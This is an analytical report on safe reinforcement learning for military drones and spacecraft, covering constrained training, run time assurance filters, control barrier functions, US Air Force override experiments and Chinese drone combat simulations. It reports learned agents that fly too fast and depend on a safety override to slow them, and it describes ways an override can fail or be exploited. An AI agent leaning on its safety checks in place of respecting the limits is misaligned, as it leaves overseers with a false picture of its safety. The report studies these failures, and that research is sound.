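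Their method also constrains the policy during training. Each update keeps the estimated cost under control and is otherwise as close as possible to the step that would improve the reward fastest. They prove that if the first policy is safe, then with high probability every later policy stays within the limit, apart from an error that shrinks as the estimates improve.

For a network with about 450 weights, like the one FFI trained for its wingman, the proof requires roughly 6.5 million simulated flights before each update to keep the estimation error below 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence over all 2,200 updates. This assumes that no entry in a single flight's gradient estimate exceeds 1. FFI's whole training run used about 13,000 flights. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not meet the bound, and that the robots were safer in practice than the theory guarantees.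 The theory explains why the method should work, but it doesn't certify the humanoid and the small drone they tested.

### Five per cent of what?

The policy in the example satisfies the constraint, but all its violations happen in context B, at twice the permitted rate. A commander about to fly a mission in context B would not find the average reassuring. The average also depends on the mix of missions. If three quarters of missions were in context B, the overall violation rate would rise to 7.5 per cent without any change in the policy.

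A stricter constraint applies the limit to each scenario $z$ separately:

$$J_C^z(\pi) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z.$$

The cautious plan alone no longer qualifies in context B. A policy that chooses there between the cautious plan and deferring with equal probability would violate the constraint 5 per cent of the time and still qualify. Bagci and colleagues therefore consider a third version, in which every plan the policy might choose must meet the limit by itself. Deferring is then the only option in context B, and the mean reward falls to 0.55.

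| Where the 5 per cent limit applies | Choice in A | Choice in B | Mean reward | Violation rate in the worse context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Risky | Risky | 1.00 | 60% |
| The average over both contexts | Cautious | Cautious | 0.80 | 10% |
| Each context | Cautious | Cautious or defer, by coin toss | 0.675 | 5% |
| Every plan chosen | Cautious | Defer | 0.55 | 0% |
| Every plan chosen, with its risk still unproven | Defer | Defer | 0.30 | 0% |

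An average is the right measure for some purposes. For example, an air force planning its total losses over a year has good reason to accept more risk where the benefit is greater. For a single decision the stricter versions are more informative, although a limit on "each scenario" still applies to an average. In the air strike study, a scenario fixes the terrain, the aircraft and the types of air defence, but the positions of the defences vary from mission to mission. A policy could meet the limit in a scenario and still fail when the defences are in certain positions. How much protection the limit gives therefore depends on how narrowly the scenarios are defined.

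### Fifty-nine clean trials

In the last row of the table, the planner doesn't know the violation rates and has to estimate them from trials. If a plan's true rate were 5 per cent or more, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ independent trials would be at most $0.95^n$. After 58 trials this bound is about 0.051, and after 59 it is about 0.0485. So the planner needs 59 trials without a violation to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent. Search's figure of 30 million trials comes from the same calculation.

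A single violation raises the number of trials required from 59 to 93. Bagci and colleagues test each policy 200 times in each scenario, so a policy can have at most four violations and still pass. Good policies often fail tests like these. A policy with a true violation rate of 3 per cent, well within the limit, has only about a one in six chance of completing 59 trials without a violation.

The cautious plan in context A never violates the constraint, but it would pass only if the learner tried it 59 times. A learner may never do that if training penalises or blocks it whenever it goes near a risky option. It would then defer everywhere, with no violations and a reward of 0.30. Bagci and colleagues point out that one can't tell from the violation record whether no acceptable plan exists or the learner failed to find one. A reported violation rate therefore means little without the share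 of missions in which the system did nothing.

The calculation also assumes that the policy stays fixed and that the trials resemble real use. The second assumption fails if an enemy studies the policy and changes tactics.

### A limit that holds at every moment

Some violations are bad enough that designers want none at all. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version in which the total cost of an episode must stay within its threshold with probability 1. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) discusses a version that applies at every time step, even during training, and mentions planetary exploration and healthcare as applications. If $S$ is the set of permitted states and $x_t$ the state at time $t$, the requirement is

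$$x_t \in S \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0.$$

A system can be within every limit now and still be unable to avoid breaking one later. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial from the Air Force Research Laboratory and university co-authors, distinguishes the *constraint set*, where no limit is currently broken, from the *safe set*, where the controller can also keep every limit from then on. A wingman 31 metres from its lead satisfies a 30-metre minimum separation, but if it is closing too fast to turn away in time, it is outside the safe set.

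For a vehicle heading straight at an obstacle, the safe set takes one line of algebra. Let $d$ now be the distance to the obstacle, $v$ the speed and $a$ the strongest available braking. Stopping takes a distance of $v^2/2a$, which must not exceed $d$. Rearranged, this is

$$h(d, v) = 2ad - v^2 \ge 0.$$

If a vehicle can brake at 2 metres per second squared and is 25 metres from an obstacle, its highest safe speed is 10 metres per second. At 12 metres per second it would need 36 metres to stop, so a collision is already inevitable even though the vehicle hasn't reached the obstacle.

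### Switching to a backup

Hobbs and colleagues present a May 2016 F-16 incident as run time assurance with a human as the untrusted controller. A student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

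*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes the Simplex filter, the simplest design for filtering a neural network's commands. At each step, the filter predicts the state that the network's command would lead to. If that state is in the safe set, the command passes unchanged. Otherwise, a simple backup controller takes over, which for the vehicle means full braking.

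The check must use the safe set, but many designs instead simulate the untrusted controller a few seconds ahead and intervene only if they predict a violation. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second, 21 metres from the wall, and the monitor simulates two seconds ahead. It predicts that the vehicle will cover 20 metres, so it doesn't intervene, even though the vehicle needs 25 metres to stop. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives counterexamples of this kind and recommends switching to the backup while it can still save the system. The paper also shows that this rule sometimes blocks the untrusted controller when using it would have been safe.

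For most machines, nobody can write the safe set as a formula. The filter can instead simulate the backup from the predicted state. If the simulated recovery breaks no limit and ends somewhere the vehicle can remain indefinitely, the state is safe. A car can stop and a drone can land, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a safe circle in which it can loiter. For a spacecraft, they suggest a safe orbit.

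A poor backup makes the whole system less useful. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a six-rotor drone whose backup cuts the power and opens a parachute. A monitor that opens the parachute too readily keeps the drone within its permitted region but finishes few missions. Lazarus and his co-authors trained the monitor by reinforcement learning, with a penalty of 1 for leaving the region and a smaller penalty for using the parachute. This gives up the guarantee and goes back to weighing one penalty against another. If the parachute penalty is 0.1, the best monitor will wait to open it until the chance of leaving the region reaches roughly 10 per cent.

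A *shield* applies the same idea to a choice among separate actions. Before the system runs, a program works out which actions in each state leave a way to stay safe, and the policy may choose only from those. According to Miller and colleagues, a shield requires a model of the system, can take a lot of computing, and must stay in place during use.

Bagci and colleagues also restrict their policy to a list of permitted plans, which they call "certified". Five trained classifiers produce the list by estimating each plan's risk, and a plan on the list can still break a limit. They state explicitly that "certified" describes a learned screen, not a formal guarantee.

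Run time assurance is attractive mainly because its proof doesn't depend on the network. Developers can retrain the network without verifying the filter again. This matters under Directive 3000.09, which requires new tests after changes, though those tests must still cover everything the filter doesn't check. Hobbs and colleagues say that the filter is meant to add confidence in a system, and that the main controller should still be somewhat trustworthy on its own.

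### Control barrier functions

A switch to full braking is abrupt. A *control barrier function* lets a filter intervene gradually, changing each command no more than necessary. The function $h$ above can serve as one, since it is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge.

Let $u$ be the vehicle's acceleration, negative when it brakes. The distance shrinks at the rate $v$ and the speed changes at the rate $u$, so $h$ changes at the rate

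$$\dot{h} = -2av - 2vu.$$

The filter requires $\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. This means that $h$ may shrink only in proportion to what is left of it, so it can approach zero but never cross it. Solving for the acceleration gives

$$u \le -a + \frac{\alpha h}{2v}.$$

For example, a vehicle is travelling towards a wall at 10 metres per second, with maximum braking of 2 metres per second squared and $\alpha = 0.5$. At 50 metres from the wall, $h$ is 100 and the vehicle may accelerate at up to 0.5 metres per second squared, so the filter reduces a network command of 1 to 0.5. At the same speed, the vehicle must brake at 1 or more when it is 35 metres away, and fully at 25 metres. The filter leaves commands within these limits unchanged.

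For a general system whose state changes as $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, the condition becomes

$$\nabla h(x)^{\top}\bigl(f(x) + g(x)u\bigr) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0,$$

where $f$ describes how the system moves by itself, $g$ describes the effect of the controls, and $\alpha$ is now an increasing function that is zero at zero. Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the network's. This is usually a quick calculation. Finding a suitable $h$ is the hard part, since some available command must satisfy the condition everywhere in the safe set.

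### Proofs for more complicated machines

One way to find the safe set is to divide the space of states into a grid and check every cell. With 100 divisions per dimension, the vehicle and wall example needs 10,000 cells. A drone with ten state variables would need $10^{20}$, far more than any computer can handle.

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) avoid the grid by proving safety only for a small region around a steady condition, where a simple controller can hold the machine indefinitely. They then train a backup policy to return the machine to that region quickly without breaking a limit. The backup policy needs no proof of its own, because at every step the filter simulates it from the current state and allows only commands that keep a successful return possible. A better backup policy can return the machine from more states, which leaves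 the main policy more freedom.

The test used a simulated ten-variable drone that had to follow a vertical loop while staying under a 3-metre ceiling. The top of the loop was at 3.5 metres, so perfect tracking would have broken the limit. With the new method, the drone stayed under the ceiling in all 10,000 test flights. It did so in 58.6 per cent of flights with Lagrangian training, and in 70.0 per cent with constrained policy optimisation, which enforces the average limit at every update. A simple large penalty for violations reached 99.9 per cent, but with about twice the position error. Comparing the new method only with Lagrangian training therefore overstates how much safety it adds, and its clearer advantage is accuracy.

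When Yun and colleagues removed the filter after training, the share of safe flights fell to zero. The network had learned to fly with the filter in place, so the filter had to stay on during flight. Adding a filter only after training also kept every flight safe, but tracking was more than 40 per cent worse. The method's filter took under a millisecond per decision, fast enough for a real drone. However, the proof assumes exactly known dynamics without random disturbances, and the study included no hardware tests.

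*Safe Receding-Horizon Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Using Constrained Approximate Dynamic Programming* (Arenas-Uribe, Gutierrez and Hoagg, 2026) accounts for one such disturbance, wind, by assuming a known maximum error in the wind estimate and adding a margin to the airspeed limits. If an aircraft must fly at 15 metres per second or more and the wind estimate could be wrong by 3, the formula requires an estimated airspeed of about 18.3. The resulting controller also handles altitude, obstacles and airspace boundaries, but so far only in simulation. A gust that pushed the error above the assumed maximum would void the guarantee. The US National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture funded this work, and the same mathematics would suit a military drone.

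### What a proof assumes

Suppose the vehicle's brakes are worn or the road is wet, so the true braking is 1.6 metres per second squared instead of 2. The vehicle reaches 25 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second, exactly the limit, and the filter applies full braking. Stopping takes 31.25 metres, so the vehicle hits the wall at about 4.5 metres per second, even though every calculation in the filter was correct. The monitor would detect $h$ turning negative on the way, but the brakes would already be fully on. Hobbs and colleagues state that a guarantee is invalid when the real system deviates significantly from its model.

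Designers can put the worst plausible braking into the formula. With 1.6 in place of 2, the highest safe speed at 25 metres drops only from 10 to 8.9 metres per second. But they have to know that 1.6 is the worst case. Engineers can measure brakes and, to some extent, wind. Limiting what an intelligent opponent might do is much harder, so guarantees of this kind are more convincing for docking a spacecraft than for air combat.

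A proof also assumes correct sensing. If the sensor reports 25 metres when the wall is 23 metres away, the vehicle will hit it even with perfect brakes. A filter can allow for a known measurement error by checking every state consistent with the reading, but it can't allow for an obstacle the camera missed or a false position from a jammed or spoofed receiver. Enemies try to cause these failures.

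Finally, the guarantee applies only to a limit that someone has written down. A proof about a safe set is part of verification, which means checking whether engineers built the system correctly. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish this from validation, which means checking whether it was the right system to build.

The air strike study by Bagci and colleagues shows that what a constraint guarantees depends on the limits chosen. A mission counts as a violation if fewer than 90 per cent of the crewed aircraft survive, if one returns with less than 15 per cent of its fuel, or if one enters closed airspace. The reward depends on destroyed targets, losses, exposure to air defences, fuel and timing. Neither the limits nor the reward includes harm to people on the ground, so a plan could kill any number of civilians near the target and still have a violation rate of zero.

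## US simulation experiments with a safety override

A proof about an override doesn't show whether the network has learned to respect a limit or to rely on the override to enforce it. Yun and colleagues found such reliance when they flew their simulated drone without its filter. The Air Force Research Laboratory's safe autonomy team had already studied the problem on a larger scale in 2022.

### Training with and without an override

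In an ablation study, researchers remove or change one component of a system at a time to find out what each one contributes. Hamilton and colleagues trained their 880 agents in 88 set-ups, each with ten agents that differed only in the random numbers used during training. They tested every agent 100 times with the override on and 100 times with it off.

In the easiest of the three tasks, the agent keeps a pendulum within one radian (57 degrees) of upright. The other two are spacecraft docking in two and in three dimensions. A 12-kilogram spacecraft starts at rest, 100 to 150 metres from another, and must come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres per second. Arriving faster counts as a crash. On the way, a speed limit tightens with the distance $d$ in metres:

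$$v \le 0.2 + 0.002054\,d.$$

This limit allows 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres and 0.24 at 20 metres. A spacecraft can therefore stay within the limit throughout its approach and still crash, because 0.24 is above the docking speed. A second limit, 10 metres per second along each axis, has no effect at these distances.

The study compared four overrides. Two switched to a backup controller, and two were filters that only adjusted the command. One of each kind checked a formula for the safe set, and the other simulated the backup controller.

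It also compared two learning algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). PPO learns only from what the current policy does, while SAC also learns from older stored experience and favours untried actions.

Some agents trained with a safety override and others without one. Some agents in each group received penalties, either for speeding or for triggering the override. Another group trained on the override's corrected commands as if the agents had chosen those commands themselves.

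### What happened with the override off

These are the PPO results for docking in two dimensions. The first two rows give ranges because the team repeated those set-ups alongside each of the four overrides.

| Training | Docked, override on | Docked, override off | Steps over the speed limit, override off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override, no penalty | 49–73% | 20–47% | 37–51% |
| No override, penalty for speeding | 67–91% | 68–93% | 0.1–0.2% |
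| Formula switch, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 67% |
| Formula switch, penalty | 88% | 89% | 0.2% |
| Simulating switch, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 84% |
| Simulating switch, penalty | 73% | 46% | 36% |
| Formula filter, no penalty | 96% | 23% | 92% |
| Formula filter, penalty | 93% | 80% | 39% |
| Simulating filter, no penalty | 96% | 19% | 93% |
| Simulating filter, penalty | 95% | 77% | 43% |

The unpenalised agents with filters had the highest success rates of any agents while the filter was on. The filter acted on about 88 per cent of their steps, so they apparently flew too fast nearly all the time and relied on it to slow them down. With the filter off, they docked in about a fifth of tests.

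The override was only part of the cause. Agents trained with neither an override nor a penalty also spent nearly half their steps above the limit, since nothing in their reward discouraged it. The override's effect is clearer among penalised agents. Those trained without an override broke the limit on about one step per flight, but for three of the four overrides, those trained with one broke it on about 150.

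The penalties in this comparison also differed in size. The agent lost at least 0.1 points for each step over the speed limit, but only 0.001 for an intervention by the override. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work, so their results don't show how much of the dependence on the override a larger penalty would have prevented.

The penalties may also explain why the formula switch did so well. Hamilton and colleagues judged it the best override for training and credited its late intervention, which lets an agent explore more. But the scores suggest that it intervened slightly too late. A clean docking earns about 2 points in total, yet unpenalised agents averaged −22.5 with this switch on. About 240 steps of very slight speeding would account for the 24-point difference, and the switch acted on 242 steps per flight. If so, agents in the penalised group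 received the full speeding penalty whenever they relied on the switch, and had a strong reason to stop.

For both switches and the formula filter, penalised agents in three dimensions docked about as often without the override as with it. The simulating filter, however, intervened on almost every step, and agents trained with it docked in only 3 per cent of tests. When the team added it to agents that had learned to dock without an override, their success rate fell from 80 per cent to 3 per cent.

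The pendulum task was too easy to be very informative. Nearly every agent scored about 985 out of 1,000 and hardly needed the override. The exception was the PPO group trained on corrected commands, which scored 851 with the override and 307 without it. Without the override, the pendulum went out of bounds after an average of 65 of 200 steps. In the docking task, PPO agents trained this way almost never succeeded.

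### How much of this is chance?

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the override, and note that different random seeds would probably have produced dependence in different agents. The first row of the table gives success rates of 47, 37, 27 and 20 per cent for four batches that, as the paper describes them, are the same experiment with the override off. A difference of ten or twenty points between two training methods could therefore be due to chance. The fall from 96 to 19 per cent is much stronger evidence, because it is so large and because it compares the same networks with and without the override.

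The study also reports that dependence is less common with SAC. The docking results are weak evidence for this, because SAC agents docked in at most 11 per cent of tests in any set-up and their success rate had little room to fall. The paper explains that the reward values were chosen with PPO in mind.

Hamilton and colleagues found that training with a penalty for violations and no override was consistently among the best methods. If the agent must stay safe while it learns, they recommend using an override and penalising the agent each time the override intervenes. A 2025 overview of the laboratory's satellite programme by Hobbs and colleagues states too broadly that agents "will become dependent" on the override unless the reward discourages it, for example by penalising interventions. The 2022 data show that agents can avoid dependence without a penalty and can become dependent despite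 one.

The team has also tried to reduce the need for the override. With researchers at Stanford, it proved that one network for docking in two dimensions would always dock without crashing from anywhere in a bounded region. Hobbs and colleagues say that such proofs are still limited to small systems with fairly simple dynamics.

### How often should an override act?

The number of interventions depends on the design of the override as well as on the agent. Agents that had learned to respect the speed limit without help triggered the formula switch about once in 763 steps. Similar agents triggered the formula filter 135 times in 794 steps, even though they broke the limit only about once per flight when the filter was off. The filter starts correcting before an agent reaches the limit, so most of its corrections were made when the agent would have stayed within the limit anyway.

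Miller and colleagues, whose co-authors include laboratory staff, used reinforcement learning to decide when to intervene. Their switching rule earns one point for each step on which the untrusted controller stays in charge and pays a large penalty for a violation. With $n$ steps in a run and a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less, the penalty is

$$p = \frac{1}{\gamma^{n}(1-\gamma)}.$$

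For the 400-step runs and $\gamma = 0.995$, the penalty comes to about 1,500. The rule can score at most 200 points, and a penalty of 1,500 on the last step still subtracts 200 after discounting, so the rule can never gain from a violation.

Miller and colleagues tested the rule on simulated cars and aircraft that follow a leader. It broke no limits, even from starting positions it had not trained on, and it often used the untrusted controller over 50 per cent more than two standard look-ahead methods did. Those methods sometimes let the follower get too close. However, the proof applies to the best possible rule, and training a neural network may not find it. The researchers therefore tested the network after each round of training and chose only from versions that had stayed safe. This is reasonable for an experiment, but it means the override itself depends on a trained network.

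### Several limits at once

A real satellite has to respect many limits at the same time. In *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*, McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used the satellite programme's simulations to study a small satellite that turns by speeding up or slowing down internal wheels. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Multiagent Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and Hobbs (2024) trained several spacecraft to photograph another from all sides.

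| Task | Limit | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Turning | Angle between sensor and Sun | At least 40°, including a 10° buffer |
| Turning | Angle between antenna and Earth | At most 90°, but the filter may break this limit |
| Turning | Temperature of one side | At most 10 °C |
| Turning | Energy in the battery | At least 1 kilojoule, about 67 seconds of normal use |
| Turning | Rate of rotation | At most 1° per second |
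| Turning | Change in rate of rotation | At most 2° per second, each second |
| Turning | Wheel speed | At most 576 radians per second (5,500 rpm) |
| Inspection | Distance to the inspected spacecraft | At least 15 metres between centres |
| Inspection | Distance between inspectors | At least 10 metres between centres |
| Inspection | Speed | 0.2 metres per second plus an allowance that grows with distance |

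The speed limit is much stricter than braking requires. Ignoring the small effects of orbital motion, a spacecraft with the thrust and mass in the inspection study could approach at nearly 4 metres per second from 100 metres away and still stop in time. The docking study's limit at that distance is about a tenth of that speed. The margin reduces the risk of a collision if a thruster fails.

McQuinn and colleagues first tested their filter on a deliberately aggressive controller that was hand-written rather than learned. Without the filter, the satellite turned too fast within seconds of a command, and its battery fell below the minimum after about 400 seconds. With the filter, the satellite violated only the flexible antenna limit, and only slightly.

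They then ran 5,000 simulations of 2,000 seconds each from random safe starting points, with no controller giving commands. The analysis did not count the antenna limit. The satellite stayed within all the other limits in 98.32 per cent of runs. Of the 84 failures, 43 involved pointing the sensor too close to the Sun, and 32 involved the battery.

A control barrier function is supposed to prevent all violations. One likely cause of the 84 failures is that no single command could satisfy every limit at once, even if each limit could be met separately. For example, the satellite might have to turn its solar panels towards the Sun to save the battery while keeping its sensor away from the Sun and its wheels below their top speed. Designers can decide in advance which limit may be broken in a conflict. When McQuinn and colleagues made the Sun limit flexible instead of the antenna limit, a satellite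 that had broken the antenna limit in an earlier run now broke the Sun limit.

If the filter found no solution, it passed on the original command unchanged. This did little harm in the 5,000 runs, where there was no command to pass on. If a neural network were issuing the commands, the filter would stop protecting the satellite just when the limits were hardest to satisfy.

### Perfect measurements and no opponent

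In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024) combined movement and turning for a single inspecting spacecraft. Their filter enforced nine limits at once, and they compared agents trained with and without it. They also tried running the filter more often than the network, so that it could correct the spacecraft between the network's decisions.

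The later study with several inspectors gave each network a rough picture of where the others were, like the output of a laser range finder. The picture stays the same size for any number of spacecraft, so one network can serve teams of different sizes. Some versions of it let the team finish more efficiently than inspectors that shared no information. But the filter received the exact position and velocity of every inspector. McQuinn and colleagues also assumed exact measurements and no outside disturbances, and the agents in the 2022 study could observe everything about their situation.

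These assumptions help isolate the effect of an override. If the sensors were noisy, the experimenter would have to work out whether a violation came from a bad measurement or a bad override. But the results provide little evidence about how an override performs when its position data is wrong.

The inspected spacecraft is also passive in all these studies. An opponent could exploit the override without breaking it, by deliberately approaching an inspector so that the collision limit forced the inspector to move away and waste fuel. The 2022 study unintentionally shows how damaging frequent intervention could be, because the filter that acted on every step left competent agents almost unable to dock.

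Every limit in these experiments is a physical quantity that engineers chose beforehand and that a sensor can measure, so the limits don't cover whether the other satellite's owner has agreed to the inspection.

### From drones to orbit

The team then added real hardware. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes tests in which drones stood in for satellites, following simulated orbits inside a cage. The drones' imperfect movements added real disturbances. The programme overview by Hobbs and colleagues reports that the spacecraft stayed on task and within their limits, but it gives no violation counts. The team also ran the software on processors suitable for spacecraft. The networks and most versions of the override took well under two milliseconds per decision, fast enough to act ten times a second. The override's calculation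 was quicker when the network's commands were already safe, so a network that has learned the limits saves computing time.

Operators in this programme could also rank one limit below another or turn a limit off while the system was running. This made the system easier to direct, but the override enforced only the limits that the operator had left on.

The newest work, *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026), reports a test in orbit in which a trained network chose where a small satellite should point. Most of its authors work at the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research organisation that Hobbs joined after leading the Air Force laboratory's safe autonomy work. One author is still at the laboratory, which cleared the paper for release.

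The satellite had to point its sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and keep it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. It cannot do both when the Sun is within 15 degrees of the target direction. As the Sun approached the target direction, the satellite turned away. It stayed within the Sun limit throughout, but after about 1,250 seconds it no longer met the pointing requirement. A separate monitor, trained on simulations to predict whether the network would meet both requirements, began to predict a failure at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before it happened.

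Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight with other satellite hardware attached. The processor tests revealed an error in calculating pointing commands and showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between them. When the team later reran the ground tests from the flight's actual starting conditions, the simulated satellite's orientation was mostly within 5 degrees of the real one's. This is good evidence that the simulations represent the satellite's motion well, at least for a manoeuvre like this one.

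It is weaker evidence about the override. Hobbs and colleagues credit the network with steering the sensor away from the Sun, but leave analysis of the override's performance to future work. They don't report how often the override intervened, and they don't report a comparison flight without it. The network may have learned to avoid the Sun, or it may have needed the override, as many of the docking agents did.

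## Simulation experiments in China and other countries

Unlike the American satellite experiments, simulations from China and Türkiye often include an opponent. In these simulations, drones evade enemy radar, chase other drones or help attack defended bases, so researchers have to decide which dangers of combat count as safety violations. They write that decision into a cost function, usually a line or two of mathematics, which is a better guide to what they mean by "safe" than the paper's title.

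### Staying out of radar range

*Research on reinforcement learning-based safe decision-making methodology for multiple unmanned aerial vehicles* (Yue, Yang and colleagues, 2023) simulates three drones attacking a target protected by a surface-to-air missile site. All four authors work at the Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an, an academy of the Chinese air force, so this is military research regardless of who funded it.

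The first drone is a decoy meant to tempt the missile site's operators into switching on their radar. It flies between 17 and 20 kilometres from the site, where the site can detect it but can't fire at it. The second drone comes within 13 kilometres to locate the target, and the third comes within 10 kilometres to hit it. Three separate radar stations can each detect a drone up to 12 kilometres away.

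Each drone has its own constrained Markov decision process. The drone incurs a cost of 1 for every step within range of a radar station, and its expected total cost must not exceed 3. A step lasts a tenth of a second, so the limit allows an average of 0.3 seconds of exposure.

The radar stations can only detect drones, so a violation in this study means being detected. The cost apparently leaves out the missile site, the only thing in the simulation that could shoot down a drone. The strike drone has to fly 7 kilometres inside the site's firing range to earn its reward.

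Yue and colleagues trained the drones with soft actor-critic and a Lagrangian price on violations. They describe how the price overshoots. It stays high for a while after the drone starts to comply, then falls to zero, and the drone goes back to ignoring the radar. Their remedy is a correction that acts at once, which makes the price

$$\beta + 10\,(Q_c - 3),$$

where $\beta$ is the ordinary multiplier and $Q_c$ is the predicted future cost. A predicted cost of 4 raises the price by 10 immediately. As printed, though, the formula also works in the other direction. A predicted cost of 2 lowers the price by 10, and if $\beta$ is below 10 the price becomes negative, so the drone earns credit for entering radar range. The working code may avoid this.

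The team trained the decoy first, used its network as the starting point for the second drone, and used the second drone's network for the third. It then tested each method on 50 random layouts.

| Method | Constraint during training | Missions completed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 92% | 3.8 |
| Soft actor-critic | None | 98% | 5.0 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | Average limit at each update | 76% | 3.0 |
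| Soft actor-critic with a price | Lagrangian | 96% | 3.0 |
| The new method | Lagrangian, with correction and transfer | 96% | 3.0 |

Compared with ordinary soft actor-critic, the new method saved two steps of radar exposure, or 0.2 seconds, and failed one more mission out of 50. It learned faster than the plain Lagrangian method but scored the same in the end. (The text also says that constrained policy optimisation went over the limit in testing, which doesn't match the 3.0 in the results.)

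A smaller experiment is better evidence for constraints because it shows how hard it is to set a fixed penalty. The team replaced the constraint with a penalty for entering radar range and tried several sizes. With no penalty, the drone flew straight through the radar's range, and with a penalty of 10 it cut the corner. At 15 it took a needlessly wide detour, and at 50 it stayed away from the radar and never finished its task.

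The drone receives only five numbers: its two coordinates, its speed, its heading and its distance to the target. Yue and colleagues give an airport as an example of what the missile site might be protecting. None of the five numbers could show whether the airport had passengers in it. The second drone's job includes "identifying" the target, but in the simulation this only means getting close enough to it.

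### Safe steps and safe flights

A cost that counts steps can fall a long way without making many more flights safe, as in *SAGE-LLM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). For comparison, the paper tests a Lagrangian method, which it credits to Yue and colleagues, on a new task where a drone has to intercept another drone among five spherical obstacles. Safety here means not hitting the obstacles.

| Method | Flights that intercepted the target | Safe steps | Flights with no dangerous step |
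|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 92% | 90.57% | 52% |
| Penalty for collisions | 56% | 92.93% | 60% |
| Lagrangian constraint | 60% | 97.52% | 48% |
| The team's earlier recovery method | 64% | 98.29% | 80% |
| SAGE-LLM | 90% | 99.73% | 92% |

The Lagrangian constraint removed about three quarters of the dangerous steps, but slightly fewer flights were free of danger than with no constraint. If one collision destroys the drone, the share of danger-free flights (last column) matters and the number of dangerous steps (the column before it) is nearly irrelevant. These results call for some caution because the researchers who ran the older method were promoting a newer one.

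SAGE-LLM itself puts a large language model in charge of planning. The model reads a description of the scene, looks up suitable tactics in a database and picks a general action, such as evading to the left. Since a phrase like that doesn't fix an exact course, Zhao and colleagues treat each action as a cone of possible directions. The cone might extend 10 degrees either side of the intended direction for precise tracking and 60 degrees for an emergency. A filter then calculates

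$$h = \min_{v}\,\min_{j}\bigl(\lVert p(v) - o_j \rVert - r_j\bigr) - d_{\text{safe}},$$

where $p(v)$ is the drone's predicted position if it flies in direction $v$, and $o_j$ and $r_j$ are the centre and radius of obstacle $j$. The result is the smallest gap to any obstacle over the whole cone, minus a safety margin. If it is negative, the plan is dangerous.

Zhao and colleagues call the resulting safety "provable", but 8 per cent of flights still included a dangerous step. One reason may be a flaw in the proof, which starts from a few basic directions, each with a command that is safe for that direction, and averages the commands to cover the directions in between. An average of safe commands isn't always safe. If a tree is straight ahead, swerving left and swerving right are both safe, but averaging the two commands would send the aircraft into the tree.

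The formula above avoids that mistake by using the worst direction in the cone. But it checks only the plan, which another controller then has to fly. If the plan is safe, that controller is a pursuit policy trained by reinforcement learning. If the plan is dangerous, it is a second language model. Apparently, both can leave the cone. The override in the Air Force laboratory's experiments, by contrast, acts on the command sent to the thrusters.

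The filter still seems to help. In tests with obstacles in random positions, 85 per cent of flights were free of danger with the full system and 45 per cent without the filter. Removing the tactics database as well raised the 45 per cent to 60, possibly because good tactical advice made the drone more aggressive. All these percentages are multiples of five, which suggests about 20 flights per version, so only the largest differences mean much. The choice of language model also mattered. With the smallest model, 65 per cent of flights were free of danger and the drone caught the target in only half.

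Six of SAGE-LLM's seven authors work at Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the "Seven Sons", and the seventh works at China Telecom's AI institute. The paper names no funder. A university's ties to the military don't show that the military paid for a particular study, so this report treats SAGE-LLM as a comparison, not as a confirmed case of military-funded research.

### A price on every metre

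*Safe Cooperative Decision-Making for Multi-UAV Pursuit–Evasion Games via Opponent Intent Inference* (Li, Feng and Zhang, April 2026) studies two drones chasing two others among obstacles that block their view. The authors are at Shenyang Ligong University, and military funding is again not established. They mention guarding restricted airspace and critical infrastructure as uses. A drone captures an opponent by keeping it within 80 metres and inside a 60-degree cone for half a second. The evaders can capture the pursuers in the same way, so the game is close to a dogfight.

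Safety means staying clear of obstacles and of one's own teammate. Li and colleagues set no budget for violations. They reward clearance instead, alongside capture, survival and smooth flying. If $d$ is the smallest distance from a pursuer to an obstacle or to its teammate, and $D$ the smallest distance between a pursuer and an evader, both in metres, the safety and capture parts of the reward are

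$$0.6\,e^{-0.1\max(0,\;30-d)} \quad\text{and}\quad e^{-0.05D}.$$

A pursuer loses about 0.38 points per step when its clearance is ten metres too small, and gains about 0.35 for closing in on an evader from 80 metres to 20. These roughly cancel out, so it has little reason to avoid cutting a corner that closely if it gains that much ground. Scoring at the end of the game involves a similar trade-off. Each captured evader adds 10 points and each lost pursuer subtracts 5, though a lost drone also forfeits 0.4 points for every remaining step.

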